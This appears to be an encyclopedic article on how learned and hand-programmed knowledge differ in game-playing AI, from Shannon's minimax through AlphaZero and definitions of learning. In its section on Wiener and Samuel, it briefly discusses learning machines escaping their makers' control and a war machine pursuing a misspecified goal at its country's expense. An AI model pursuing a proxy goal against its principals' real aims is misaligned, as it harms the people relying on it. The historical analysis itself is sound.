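# Learned and Hand-Supplied Knowledge in AI Systems: How a Learning Machine Differs from a Programmed Search

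## How a search program and a learning program work

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can contain two kinds of knowledge about its task. People write in hand-supplied knowledge, such as a rule, a fact or a number for the worth of a rook. Learned knowledge comes from a training procedure that uses data or practice to produce content no person set. Most working systems contain both, in different parts, and the mixture affects how well they perform and how far people can predict, inspect or repair them. Board games show the difference most clearly, because programmers have built chess, checkers and Go programs on both kinds of knowledge and every game ends in a countable result.

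### The game tree and minimax

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) set out the design that many chess programs still follow in outline. Starting from the current position, the program lists every legal move, then every legal reply to each move, then every answer to each reply. These moves can be drawn as a branching diagram called the game tree, with the current position at the root and one branch for each move.

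A chess program could play perfectly if it followed every line of play to the end of the game, marked each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, and worked backward to the current position. Shannon calculated why no machine can do this. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10<sup>120</sup>. A computer that checked one of these lines every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position in a dictionary is also infeasible, since there are around 10<sup>43</sup> positions.

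The program looks only a few moves ahead. It scores each position where it stops, high if the position is good for the program and low if it is good for the opponent, and carries the scores back to the current position by a rule called minimax. It keeps the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move, because it assumes the opponent will find the most damaging reply. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores that Black can force are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Minimax does not take into account that one of the other moves might lead to a much better position if Black blundered.

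The same step works at any depth, but the computing time grows quickly. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which takes more than 15 minutes at a microsecond per position.

### Scoring a position

The evaluation function is the part of the program that scores a position without looking further ahead. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes a search function paired with an evaluation function as the common architecture of programs for chess, checkers and Othello.

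For a few games an exact evaluation exists. In Nim, where two players take turns removing matches from piles, one can write the size of each pile in binary and stack the numbers in a column. If every column of digits contains an even number of ones, the player about to move is lost. Nobody has found a rule like that for chess, so a chess program has to estimate, and it estimates from things it can count. A measurable property of the position, such as the number of rooks or the number of legal moves, is a feature. The number that sets how much a feature counts is its weight. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum,

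$$f(P) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where each $x$ is a feature of position $P$ and each $w$ is its weight. Shannon's example gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, which are the values in ordinary chess manuals. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available, with the opponent's totals subtracted throughout. He described the half and the tenth as only his own rough estimate. He also warned that such a formula makes sense only in quiet positions: halfway through an exchange of queens one side is a whole queen ahead, for exactly one move.

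A toy chess program scores each position with a weighted sum of two features, material and mobility. Material is the value of the program's pieces minus the opponent's, in pawns. Mobility is the program's number of legal moves minus the opponent's. A programmer sets the weights by hand, using 1 for material and, following Shannon, 0.1 for mobility. The program must choose between moves A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. After move A, the replies lead to positions with (material, mobility) of (1, −4) or (2, −6), which score 0.6 and 1.4. After move B, they lead to (0, 3) or (0, 5), which score 0.3 and 0.5. The worst case is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so the program plays A, which gains at least a pawn but leaves it with fewer legal moves than the opponent.

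### Training the weights

Whether a tenth of a pawn is the right weight for mobility is an empirical question, and a program of this design cannot test it. Shannon said the machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes, so only a change to the program could improve its play. He suggested that a higher-level program might adjust the weights based on the results of past games, but thought the methods then available were not very practical.

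Training automates that adjustment. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe its most common form. The computer takes an example and measures the error between the program's output and the desired output. For each weight, it works out whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the error, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more examples until the error stops falling.

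The toy program can go through this by hand. Suppose the training data include a position with level material and a mobility of 4, and suppose that past games show such a position to be worth 2 pawns. With the typed-in weights the program scores it at 0.4, which is 1.6 too low. The slope of the squared error with respect to the mobility weight is 2 × (0.4 − 2) × 4 = −12.8, so raising the weight reduces the error. If the procedure moves the weight by a hundredth of the slope, it goes from 0.1 to 0.228. A second step takes it to about 0.315, and after ten steps it stands at 0.49, closing in on 0.5, where the score is exactly 2. The material weight stays at 1, because material is level in this position and contributes nothing to the error. (A real training run uses a great many positions that pull the weights in different directions, and the result is a compromise among them.)

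With the fitted weights the same choice between A and B comes out the other way:

| Move and reply | Material | Mobility | Score, typed-in weights (1, 0.1) | Score, fitted weights (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first reply | 1 | −4 | 0.6 | −1 |
| A, second reply | 2 | −6 | 1.4 | −1 |
| B, first reply | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| B, second reply | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The worst case is now −1 for A and 1.5 for B, so the program plays B. It switches to B once the mobility weight passes one seventh, about 0.14, which means the first training step was enough to change the move. The search code is identical in both versions. Only the source of the weights differs, and the running program contains no record of that source. It would also have played B if a person had typed in 0.5. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) recounts a similar change in the leading chess program Stockfish in 2020,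 when a trained network became the main source of scores inside its search.

In the toy program, a person, not the training, chose material and mobility as the features to count. This division of labour was normal for decades. According to LeCun and colleagues, engineers with expert knowledge of the subject designed the features, and the learning procedure set their weights.

A neural network removes much of that design work. It is a function with many weights, arranged in layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before it and passes the sum through a non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The non-linear function lets the value of an extra legal move depend on everything else on the board. Without it, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, which gives that move the same value in every position.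 Training works as it did for two weights, except that the computer finds the slope for every weight by working backward through the layers from the error at the output.

Training also determines what the units in the middle layers measure. LeCun and colleagues note that in a network that classifies photographs, the first layer typically detects edges, the next detects small arrangements of edges, and later ones detect parts of familiar objects, though no engineer specified any of this. The number of weights has grown greatly. In 2015 the same researchers wrote that a typical system had hundreds of millions, while *Kimi K3*, a language model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to its developers.

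People still write the procedure that adjusts a learning program. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, contrasts two traditions in AI. One designs symbols and rules of inference by hand. The other learns its representations from data, using rules for changing the connection strengths that are themselves designed by hand or evolved.

### Searching and learning are separate questions

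The toy program searched in both versions but learned in only one. Whether a program searches is therefore a separate question from whether it learned, and all four combinations of answers exist.

| | No training | Training supplied part of the content |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches** | Shannon's chess design (1950) | AlphaZero (2017) |
| **Does not search** | Torres y Quevedo's endgame machine (1914) | MENACE (1961) |

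The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a device that played king and rook against a lone king. Shannon mentions it as a forerunner. This ending is simple enough for an explicit set of rules to give a satisfactory move every time, so the machine did not need to look ahead, and it never changed. DeepMind's AlphaZero combines a tree search that people wrote with a network trained on games AlphaZero played against itself.

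MENACE was a machine made of matchboxes that learned without searching. Brooks, in *[FoR&AI] Machine Learning Explained*, describes how the British researcher Donald Michie, who had no easy access to a computer, built it to play noughts and crosses. It had 304 boxes, one for each essentially different position in which it had a choice of move, and each box held coloured beads that stood for the possible moves. An operator found the box for the current position, drew a bead at random and played that move. If the machine lost, the operator threw away the beads it had used. After a draw, the operator put each bead back with one extra of the same colour, and after a win with three extra. This made moves that had worked more likely to be drawn again, without any calculation of what the opponent might do next.

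A large trained network can play chess without a programmed search, although it may develop some look-ahead during training. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) lists a 2024 DeepMind network that reaches grandmaster level by choosing a move directly from the board position.

The table sorts whole systems, but the two questions are more useful when asked of each part. In MENACE, the 1,087 bead counts were learned. Michie supplied the rest: the list of positions, the number of beads for a win, and the decision to treat rotated and mirrored boards as one position. That decision cut the number of boxes from 2,201 to 304 and meant that what was learned about one corner of the board applied to the other three. In AlphaZero, the scoring is learned but the search is not.

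In Shannon's design, a person wrote every instruction but not the moves themselves. The program contains directions for listing moves, scoring positions and comparing scores. It chose move A in the position above by calculation, without an instruction to play that move. The rules of Torres y Quevedo's machine, by contrast, did prescribe what to play. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky wrote that even when we do not know exactly how to solve a problem, we may be able to program a machine to search through a large space of attempted solutions. The programmer needs a way to recognise a solution, or at least to tell a better attempt from a worse one. Minsky added that a plain search of this sort is usually hopelessly inefficient, and he saw learning as one way to improve it, by using earlier experience to direct the search.

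Shannon noted that the designer of such a program could in principle calculate its move in any position, and so play as well as the machine. In practice the calculation would take far too long, and with equal time, the machine might well play better than the designer.

### Measuring playing strength

To compare programs one needs a measure of strength, and the usual one is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is $D$ points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

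$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. The International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2023) uses a printed table that differs slightly from the formula at larger gaps. For a lead of 400 points, the table lists 0.92 and the formula gives 0.91. After each event the rating changes by $K(A - E)$, where $A$ is the actual score, $E$ is the expected score, and $K$ is a constant that limits the change (Irish Chess Union, *Basic Rating Formulae*). This resembles the training step above, because the size of the correction depends on how far the prediction was from the result.

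Dionisopoulos and colleagues quote a computer rating list of April 2026 that put Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, at 3444. With that 208-point rating advantage, Stockfish should score about 77 points in a hundred games against Leela. *PAWN* (2026) gives a much wider gap between the original Stockfish, at 2747, and Stockfish 18, at 3692. The original should score less than half a point in a hundred games against Stockfish 18.

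Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only when the players are linked by games against each other or against common opponents. The DeepMind network that plays without a written search earned its 2895 rating in fast games on the website Lichess, so the difference between that and Stockfish's 3652 is meaningless. A rating also measures a whole program running on particular hardware at a particular speed. Stockfish's search code and evaluation both changed between 2008 and version 18, so the 945-point difference between the two versions doesn't show how much of the gain came from learned weights. Measuring that requires playing two versions against each other with the same search and hardware but different weights.

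## The claim that a machine does only what it was told

People have long objected that a machine can return only what somebody put into it. If so, learned knowledge is just a roundabout form of hand-supplied knowledge. Ada Lovelace made the classic statement of this objection in the 1840s, in a commentary on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

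### Turing's reply and the child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought Lovelace's remark was reasonable given the evidence she had. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that it did not rule out building a machine that learns. Turing added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any digital machine that learns.

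Turing then took up a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He answered that machines surprised him constantly, usually because he had guessed what they would do instead of working it out. A programmer who knows every rule in a program still has to calculate what it will do, though philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict, from studying these replies, what it would give for an untried number. Nothing in his account of this program involves learning.

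Turing proposed learning partly to save labour. He guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, some sixty programmers would take fifty years to write that much by hand. He suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. Punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and reward would make it more likely to. MENACE's beads later worked this way. Rewards and punishments carry very little information, so Turing also wanted the teacher to give orders in some symbolic language. He taught one child machine a few things, but considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

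Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules describe completely how it will react. He answered that the rules that change are only temporarily valid, and he drew a parallel with the United States Constitution. In the toy chess program described earlier, training changed the mobility weight at every step but left the rule for changing it the same.

Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at each moment.

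### Ashby's chess player

Turing compared making a child machine to evolution, with changes to the machine as mutations and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, applied the same mechanism to chess in *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* (1952). He argued that a machine can outplay its designer because random variation can supply ways of playing that the designer never thought of, and selection can keep the ones that win.

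One of Turing's examples shows that a programmer who supplies a test for the answer does not need to know the answer in advance. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A program can try numbers at random, or in order from 51, and test each one. It will stop at 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Turing described learning as a similar search for a form of behaviour that will satisfy the teacher.

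A commentary on Ashby (1956) makes the general point that generating moves or answers is easy, but selecting the right ones is hard. By this argument, if people can write a program that does the selecting, they can build a machine more intelligent than its designer.

One can object that the designer still supplies the standard of selection. In chess this weakens the argument only slightly, since the rules determine who has won and a weak player can write them down. The argument is much less convincing where the only available test is the designer's own opinion of a move, because a machine selected that way would tend to inherit the designer's misjudgements.

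As Shannon noted, a designer might also lose to a program that has learned nothing. Ashby's route adds the possibility of a better scoring rule.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program that improved its own scoring with practice. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took such programs as evidence against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people understood this belief to mean that they could interrupt a machine or change its policy whenever they liked. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that this confidence was misplaced.

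Norbert Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, the checkers machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. He granted that they worked from a fixed list of factors, but he saw originality in their tactics and even in the weights they gave those factors. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker.

A person who loses a game to a program can still rewrite it or switch it off. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) considered a chess machine that defeats its designer, and observed that the designer could easily weaken its play.

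Wiener's argument about time is stronger. He accepted that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they build. But they have to understand it before it has finished acting, just as a driver has to react before the car hits the wall. If a machine works faster than its operators can follow, they may have a working off switch and not know that they should use it.

Norbert Wiener also worried about the goals people give to machines. He thought learning machines would probably one day control the weapons in a push-button war. Nobody could train them on real wars of that kind, so they would have to learn from war games, with some rule for deciding who had won. If that rule did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" by sacrificing the country's survival. In another of his examples, a bottle factory that does no learning is programmed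 for maximum productivity and could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner knew to stop it. He compared such cases to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. The extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* begins "A machine is not a genie". He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer specified.

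He held this view even though he agreed with Wiener about the results. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that the checkers program consistently beat Samuel. Samuel attributed this to the machine's memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He expected that programs would come to modify their own rules, and even the way they modify them, but insisted that a person would first have to show them how. Samuel (1981) still described Wiener's later attitude as an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation.

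### Fixed, foreseen or intended

"Only what it was told" can mean that the code and inputs determine the machine's behaviour, that its maker can foresee the behaviour, or that its maker intended it. Samuel's reply began with the idea that instructions determine what a machine does and moved from there to the programmer's intentions. Wiener was mainly concerned with whether people can foresee the behaviour in time to act.

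The claim that a machine does only what it was told is true of both a programmed search and a learning machine if it means only that code and inputs determine the machine's behaviour. A learning machine's inputs also include every training game and any random numbers it drew, but the same inputs always give the same result. Wiener did not need to deny this. The claim in this sense is true of any digital computer that works properly, so it is no evidence that one machine is safer or easier to control than another.

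Samuel's exception for malfunctions also covers less than it seems to. Turing had distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes the machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine working as designed produces a false statement. A machine that generalises from examples will sometimes reach a false conclusion even when all its parts are working correctly.

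Designers can fail to foresee what a programmed search will do, just as they can with a learning machine. The designer of Shannon's chess program could in principle calculate its move, but not in the time a game allows. The British statistician I. J. Good gave an example from geometry in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. By his account, a program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image. Triangles AOB and BOA have matching sides and share the angle at O, so they are congruent. He thought some of the machine proofs were better than any the programmers would have come up with. The saying that a computer does only what it is programmed to do was beginning to wear thin, he wrote.

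The designer of a programmed search knows its premises but has not worked out all their consequences. Learning makes the machine's behavior even harder to foresee, because the designer doesn't know some of the premises either. The designer of the toy chess program chose its initial weights, and so could check on paper why it preferred move A. To foresee the switch to move B after training, the designer would have had to work through the training data as well as the chess.

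When a model has only two weights, anyone can read the fitted values and repeat the calculation. A list of the trillions of weights in *Kimi K3* would not help a reader in the same way. Good suggested that we would tend to call a machine's decision a "judgement" when its designers and programmers did not fully understand its logic, and he expected training by reinforcement to produce such cases.

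Samuel acknowledged that a machine as complex as the brain, acting independently of people, might be an exception to his view. But Burck reports that Samuel thought building a reasonable copy of the brain's connections was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Samuel also expected people's control over such a machine to grow with their understanding of thought. Nobody has copied the brain, but engineers have since trained very large networks without specifying what the units inside them measure, and without first gaining the understanding Samuel thought they would need.

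People can predict a good deal about a machine even when they cannot foresee its moves. A chess program's Elo rating predicts its average score against a weaker opponent, but not its individual moves. Anyone who could work out a stronger player's moves in time could play them and be just as strong, so a designer who keeps losing to a program cannot be predicting its moves. But people can be confident only about the result that the program is good at producing. Someone who knows that Wiener's war machine is excellent at scoring points can expect it to score points, but cannot infer from this whether the country will survive.

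Samuel's account of intention does not distinguish what a person wants from what follows from the person's instructions. The account still works well for a chess program, whose designer wants it to win and would welcome a good move nobody had thought of. In the bottle factory, however, people gave the instruction to maximise output, and the unsalable bottles follow from it. By Samuel's rule the surplus is therefore one of their subsidiary intentions, although the owner would have paid to prevent it.

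Samuel and Wiener also used the genie differently. Samuel meant that machines have no magic and no will. Wiener told these stories because the magic in them grants exactly what was asked. He agreed that a machine does what it was told, and he was warning of the danger in that. Samuel had some grounds for his reading of Wiener, who also compared intelligent machines to slaves who come to dominate their masters. Yet in 1952 Wiener had written that the dangers of machines were merely those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", and Samuel quoted this in 1981 as still valid.

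A mistaken goal can cause this kind of damage in either a programmed search or a learning machine. In a learning machine, the training data can also introduce aims or preferences that nobody chose. If the toy chess program took its weights from games between beginners, who often fail to take advantage of an extra piece, it would probably undervalue material, and it would play badly against strong opponents even though its maker had asked only for wins.

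In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders argue that the makers of autonomous programs are more like parents than like a god who creates a universe, and that they are not automatically to blame for what the programs do. Like parents, developers cannot fully foresee how their creations will behave. But they have more control than parents do, because they can choose the training data and withdraw a program that turns out badly.

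## What counts as learning: definitions and tests

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about how much control a programmer keeps over a learning machine, but both assumed that the checkers program had learned. Researchers who later tried to define learning disagreed about whether it includes cases like this one, in which a program starts from the rules of a game and improves by playing.

### Learning as improvement

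In the early 1980s most AI researchers used a definition of learning by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field. He described it as a change in a system that lets the system do the same task, or a similar one, better the next time.

Scott, in *Learning*, objected in 1983 that this definition covers too much. A man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better the next time, but it would be odd to say that he has learned something. The definition also leaves out some learning. When Scott mentions that he was born on a Tuesday, the reader learns a fact, but it is hard to think of a task that this improves. Excluding useless facts would not help, because nobody can tell in advance which facts are useless. A visitor who notices a town's public library gains nothing from knowing where it is until somebody asks the way there.

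Samuel's checkers program poses another difficulty for Simon's definition. When it learned from games against weak opponents, it became worse at beating strong ones. Under the definition, whether those games taught it anything depends on how strong its next opponent is.

Scott proposed instead that learning is "the organization of experience". A system learns if it builds a record of its past dealings with its environment that it can itself retrieve and interpret. A new razor blade no longer counts as learning, because it holds no record of earlier shaves. Nor do facts and rules of inference that the designer put in at the start. Unlike Simon's definition, Scott's depends on where the knowledge came from. It is unclear, though, what it takes to "interpret" a record. The toy chess program's mobility weight summarises many past games, but nobody could recover a single one from it. Scott seems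 to have applied the interpretation requirement loosely, since he described the weights in Samuel's program as a model of how its opponents play.

Simon also doubted that machines should learn at all. People learn slowly, but one program's knowledge can be copied to another, so he asked why we shouldn't program the knowledge in directly. Scott replied that experts often cannot say what they know. A grandmaster, for example, cannot write down a procedure that would reproduce his own play. Such knowledge can be copied between machines only after one of them has acquired it.

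Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) gives a more careful version of the improvement definition. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For a checkers program, T is playing checkers, P might be the share of games it wins, and E is the games it has played. This definition excludes the razor because no experience caused its improvement. It also addresses the problem of weak opponents by requiring the researcher to state whether P counts wins against weak players or strong ones. Mitchell accepted that an ordinary database also fits his definition, since it answers questions better after its users update it.

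### Learning as a justified guess

None of these definitions requires that the system have good grounds for what it comes to believe. Leslie Valiant, who in 1984 treated learning as the acquisition of knowledge without explicit programming, added that requirement. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning*, a survey that shares its title with Mitchell's book, sets out the criterion. Suppose there is a correct rule $F$ for sorting objects into two groups, and that after seeing $m$ random examples the program settles on a rule $\hat F$. Its error is the probability that it misclassifies the next object, drawn in the same way as the examples. The program learns if

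$$\Pr[\text{error}(F,\hat F) > \varepsilon] < \delta$$

for small numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The rule is then "probably approximately correct".

The number of examples this takes depends on how many rules the program is prepared to consider. A rule with an error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with one random example with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and with all $m$ of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If there are $|H|$ candidate rules, the chance that any bad one survives is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires no more than

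$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln|H|\right)$$

examples. Suppose each object has ten yes-or-no features, and the program considers only rules of the form "large and red and not square". Each feature can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent, which makes 3<sup>10</sup> rules. For an error of at most 10%, with 95% confidence, 140 examples are enough. If the program considers every possible way of sorting the objects, the formula gives 7,128 examples, although only 1,024 different objects exist. Learning from a small sample therefore depends on a restriction that the sample did not supply, and in practice a person usually chooses it.

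Valiant's criterion rules out lucky guesses. The toy chess program switched to move B after a single training position, which was too little evidence to justify the switch, however good the move was. The criterion is harder to apply to self-play. It assumes that the examples and the later tests come from the same fixed source, but a program that plays itself changes the games it sees as it gets stronger.

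### Dietterich's test

A program can improve because it has found something out, or because it has become quicker at using what it already knew. In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Dietterich (1986) distinguished these two cases by first asking what it means for a program to know something.

Dietterich started from Allen Newell's idea of the knowledge level, at which an observer describes a system only by its goals and knowledge and ignores how it works inside. The observer assumes that the system is rational, meaning that if it knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action or another that also works. The observer then ascribes to the system whatever goals and knowledge would make its behaviour rational. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, a later chapter that rewrites the 1986 argument, Dietterich uses the example of a cat called Garfield who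 opens a refrigerator and eats everything in it. The natural explanation is that Garfield wants food and knows that the refrigerator contains some. He might instead believe that the refrigerator is about to explode and that only eating the contents can prevent it. Both explanations fit the behaviour, so the observer has to judge which is plausible.

The later chapter also gives the system unlimited computing time before it acts. Newell had said that when people say a chess program can't avoid a tie because it doesn't know about repeated positions, they mean that no amount of processing by the existing program would find the right move. Dietterich turned this into a test for learning, in which the tester decides where the system begins and ends, works out what it would do with unlimited computing time, and ascribes knowledge to it on that basis. The tester then repeats the process after training.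 The system has learned at the knowledge level if the ascribed knowledge has changed, and at the symbol level if the system has only become faster. Nobody can run a program forever, but one can often tell from its code whether more time would change its choices.

One of his examples is a program that decides whether one object can safely be stacked on another. It starts with a general theory from which it can prove the answer for any two objects, but slowly. A trainer shows it an object with volume 3 and density 2 resting safely on one with volume 5 and density 4. The program proves that this is safe and extracts from the proof the rule that *x* can go on *y* if the volume of *x* times its density is less than the same product for *y*. From then on it only has to multiply and compare, which is much faster. By this test, though, it learned nothing, because it could already have proved every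 answer that the rule gives. The training example only showed it which proof was worth shortening.

A database written in the programming language Prolog, by contrast, does learn at the knowledge level. Suppose a user types in that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. The database returns yes when asked whether Socrates is mortal, and no when asked about Homer, which Dietterich reads as "don't know". No amount of computing would change the second answer, because nothing in the database connects Homer with men. When the user then types in that Homer is a man, the answer becomes yes.

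Ross Quinlan's program ID3 infers general rules from examples, and the rules cover cases that the examples do not. Given only a small red square labelled pretty, it classifies everything as pretty. When a large black square labelled ugly is added, its rule becomes that red things are pretty and black things are ugly. The choice of colour is arbitrary, because size would separate the two examples just as well. A person could not predict this rule from the examples alone, and would also need to know that ID3 favours the smallest set of tests that fits them.

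| Program | What training changes | Learns at the knowledge level? | Can its new answers be deduced from what it knew and was told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-to-stack | Speed | No | Yes |
| Prolog database | One stored fact | Yes | Yes |
| ID3 | A general rule | Yes | No |

The Prolog result shows that knowledge can be both learned and hand-supplied under this test. A person typed in the fact about Homer, but it still counts as learning because the test detects only whether knowledge has changed, not where it came from. The last column of the table is closer to the distinction between written and trained systems, because only ID3 ended up with content that nobody had stated and that did not follow from anything stated.

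When training only makes a program faster, its old answers can be used to check the new ones. ID3's choice between colour and size can't be checked this way, because nothing it was given determines which was right.

### Applying the test to self-play

Under Dietterich's test, a grandmaster's years of study count as symbol-level learning, because unlimited search from the rules of chess gives perfect play. The training of a game-playing program like Samuel's counts as symbol-level learning for the same reason. Dietterich called this result "very unsatisfying", because grandmasters certainly seem to know more than beginners. He proposed treating the grandmaster as two parts, one that knows the rules and could search exhaustively, and a store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions, which gains knowledge as the grandmaster studies.

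The same reasoning extends to AlphaZero, which appeared three decades later. With unlimited time, its search would find perfect moves before the first training game, so all its training adds only speed. (This assumes that the search eventually tries every move. If it discarded some moves for good on the network's advice, a bad network could still mislead it.)

We can also treat the network alone as the system, with a board position as input and a preferred move as output. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so giving it more time doesn't change the move it picks. It picks moves more or less arbitrarily with its random starting weights and picks strong ones after training, so this system has clearly learned at the knowledge level. The weights and training games are the same in both cases, and the only difference is what we count as part of the system.

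Even for the two-weight chess program, whether training the mobility weight adds knowledge depends on why the search stops after one move for each side. If that limit is part of the design, more time makes no difference, and the training adds knowledge. If the program stops there only because it runs out of time, the training adds no knowledge, because with unlimited time the program would search to the end of every game and not need the weight.

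Dietterich pointed out that if the boundary encloses the whole universe, knowledge-level learning is impossible because nothing can come in from outside. If it encloses a single memory unit, the unit learns whenever something is stored in it. The 1986 paper allowed for learning without input, with the example of an imaginary program that generates random sentences and believes those that do not contradict what it already believes. The later chapter requires input but counts a genuine source of randomness as input. Genuinely random choices in AlphaZero's training games would still not make its training count as knowledge-level learning, because they would not change how well it plays with unlimited search.

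The test works well for a program like safe-to-stack, whose slow method is still usable. In chess, the slow method would take longer than the universe has existed, and treating the difference between knowing the rules and playing well as a matter of speed hides nearly everything of interest. Dietterich lists one unfortunate consequence as being that a program with the rules would also "know the optimal strategy". His survey mentions an alternative by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, under which one might count only beliefs that a program has stored or can work out within a fixed time. By that standard, AlphaZero learns a great deal, but so does any program that somebody has merely made faster, so the test no longer draws the distinction it was meant to draw.

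### Information for an observer with limited computing

Information theory has the same problem with self-play. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and AlphaZero's training algorithm is also short, yet the trained network has tens of millions of weights. The two standard measures of information don't explain where the content of those weights came from. Shannon entropy is the average unpredictability of a source, and no deterministic calculation can increase it. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. It is very low for AlphaZero's weights, because a short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed would eventually output them. Both measures, like Dietterich's test, allow unlimited computation.

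Finzi and colleagues set a time limit $T$ instead. Let $X$ be a dataset drawn at random from some source. Consider every program $P$ that can, within the limit, assign a probability to any such dataset and generate samples with those probabilities. One can describe the data by first writing out the program, which takes $|P|$ bits, and then encoding the data with its help, which takes $\log_2 1/P(X)$ bits and so costs more when the program considers the data unlikely. The best program makes the total as short as possible on average:

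$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The two parts of the total then get separate names:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the structure that an observer with this much computing can extract. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

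A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten is tossed 1,000 times. A program that assigns heads and tails equal probability needs 1,000 bits to encode the tosses, and one that contains the correct bias needs about 469. If the programs themselves are 30 and 50 bits long, the totals are 1,030 and about 519 bits. If no other program has a smaller total than the second, the epiplexity is that program's length, 50 bits, and the time-bounded entropy is the roughly 469 bits it needs to encode the tosses.

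The time limit matters most for pseudorandom numbers. A good generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Shannon entropy is only the length of the seed. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to fast programs, the time-bounded entropy is close to the string's full length and the epiplexity is close to a small constant, so the observer can predict almost none of the string and learn almost nothing from it.

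Nobody can search through all programs, so they estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Before the network trains on each new example, they record its loss, which is the number of bits it needs to encode that example. From this they subtract the bits that the finished network would need for the same example, and add up the differences:

$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

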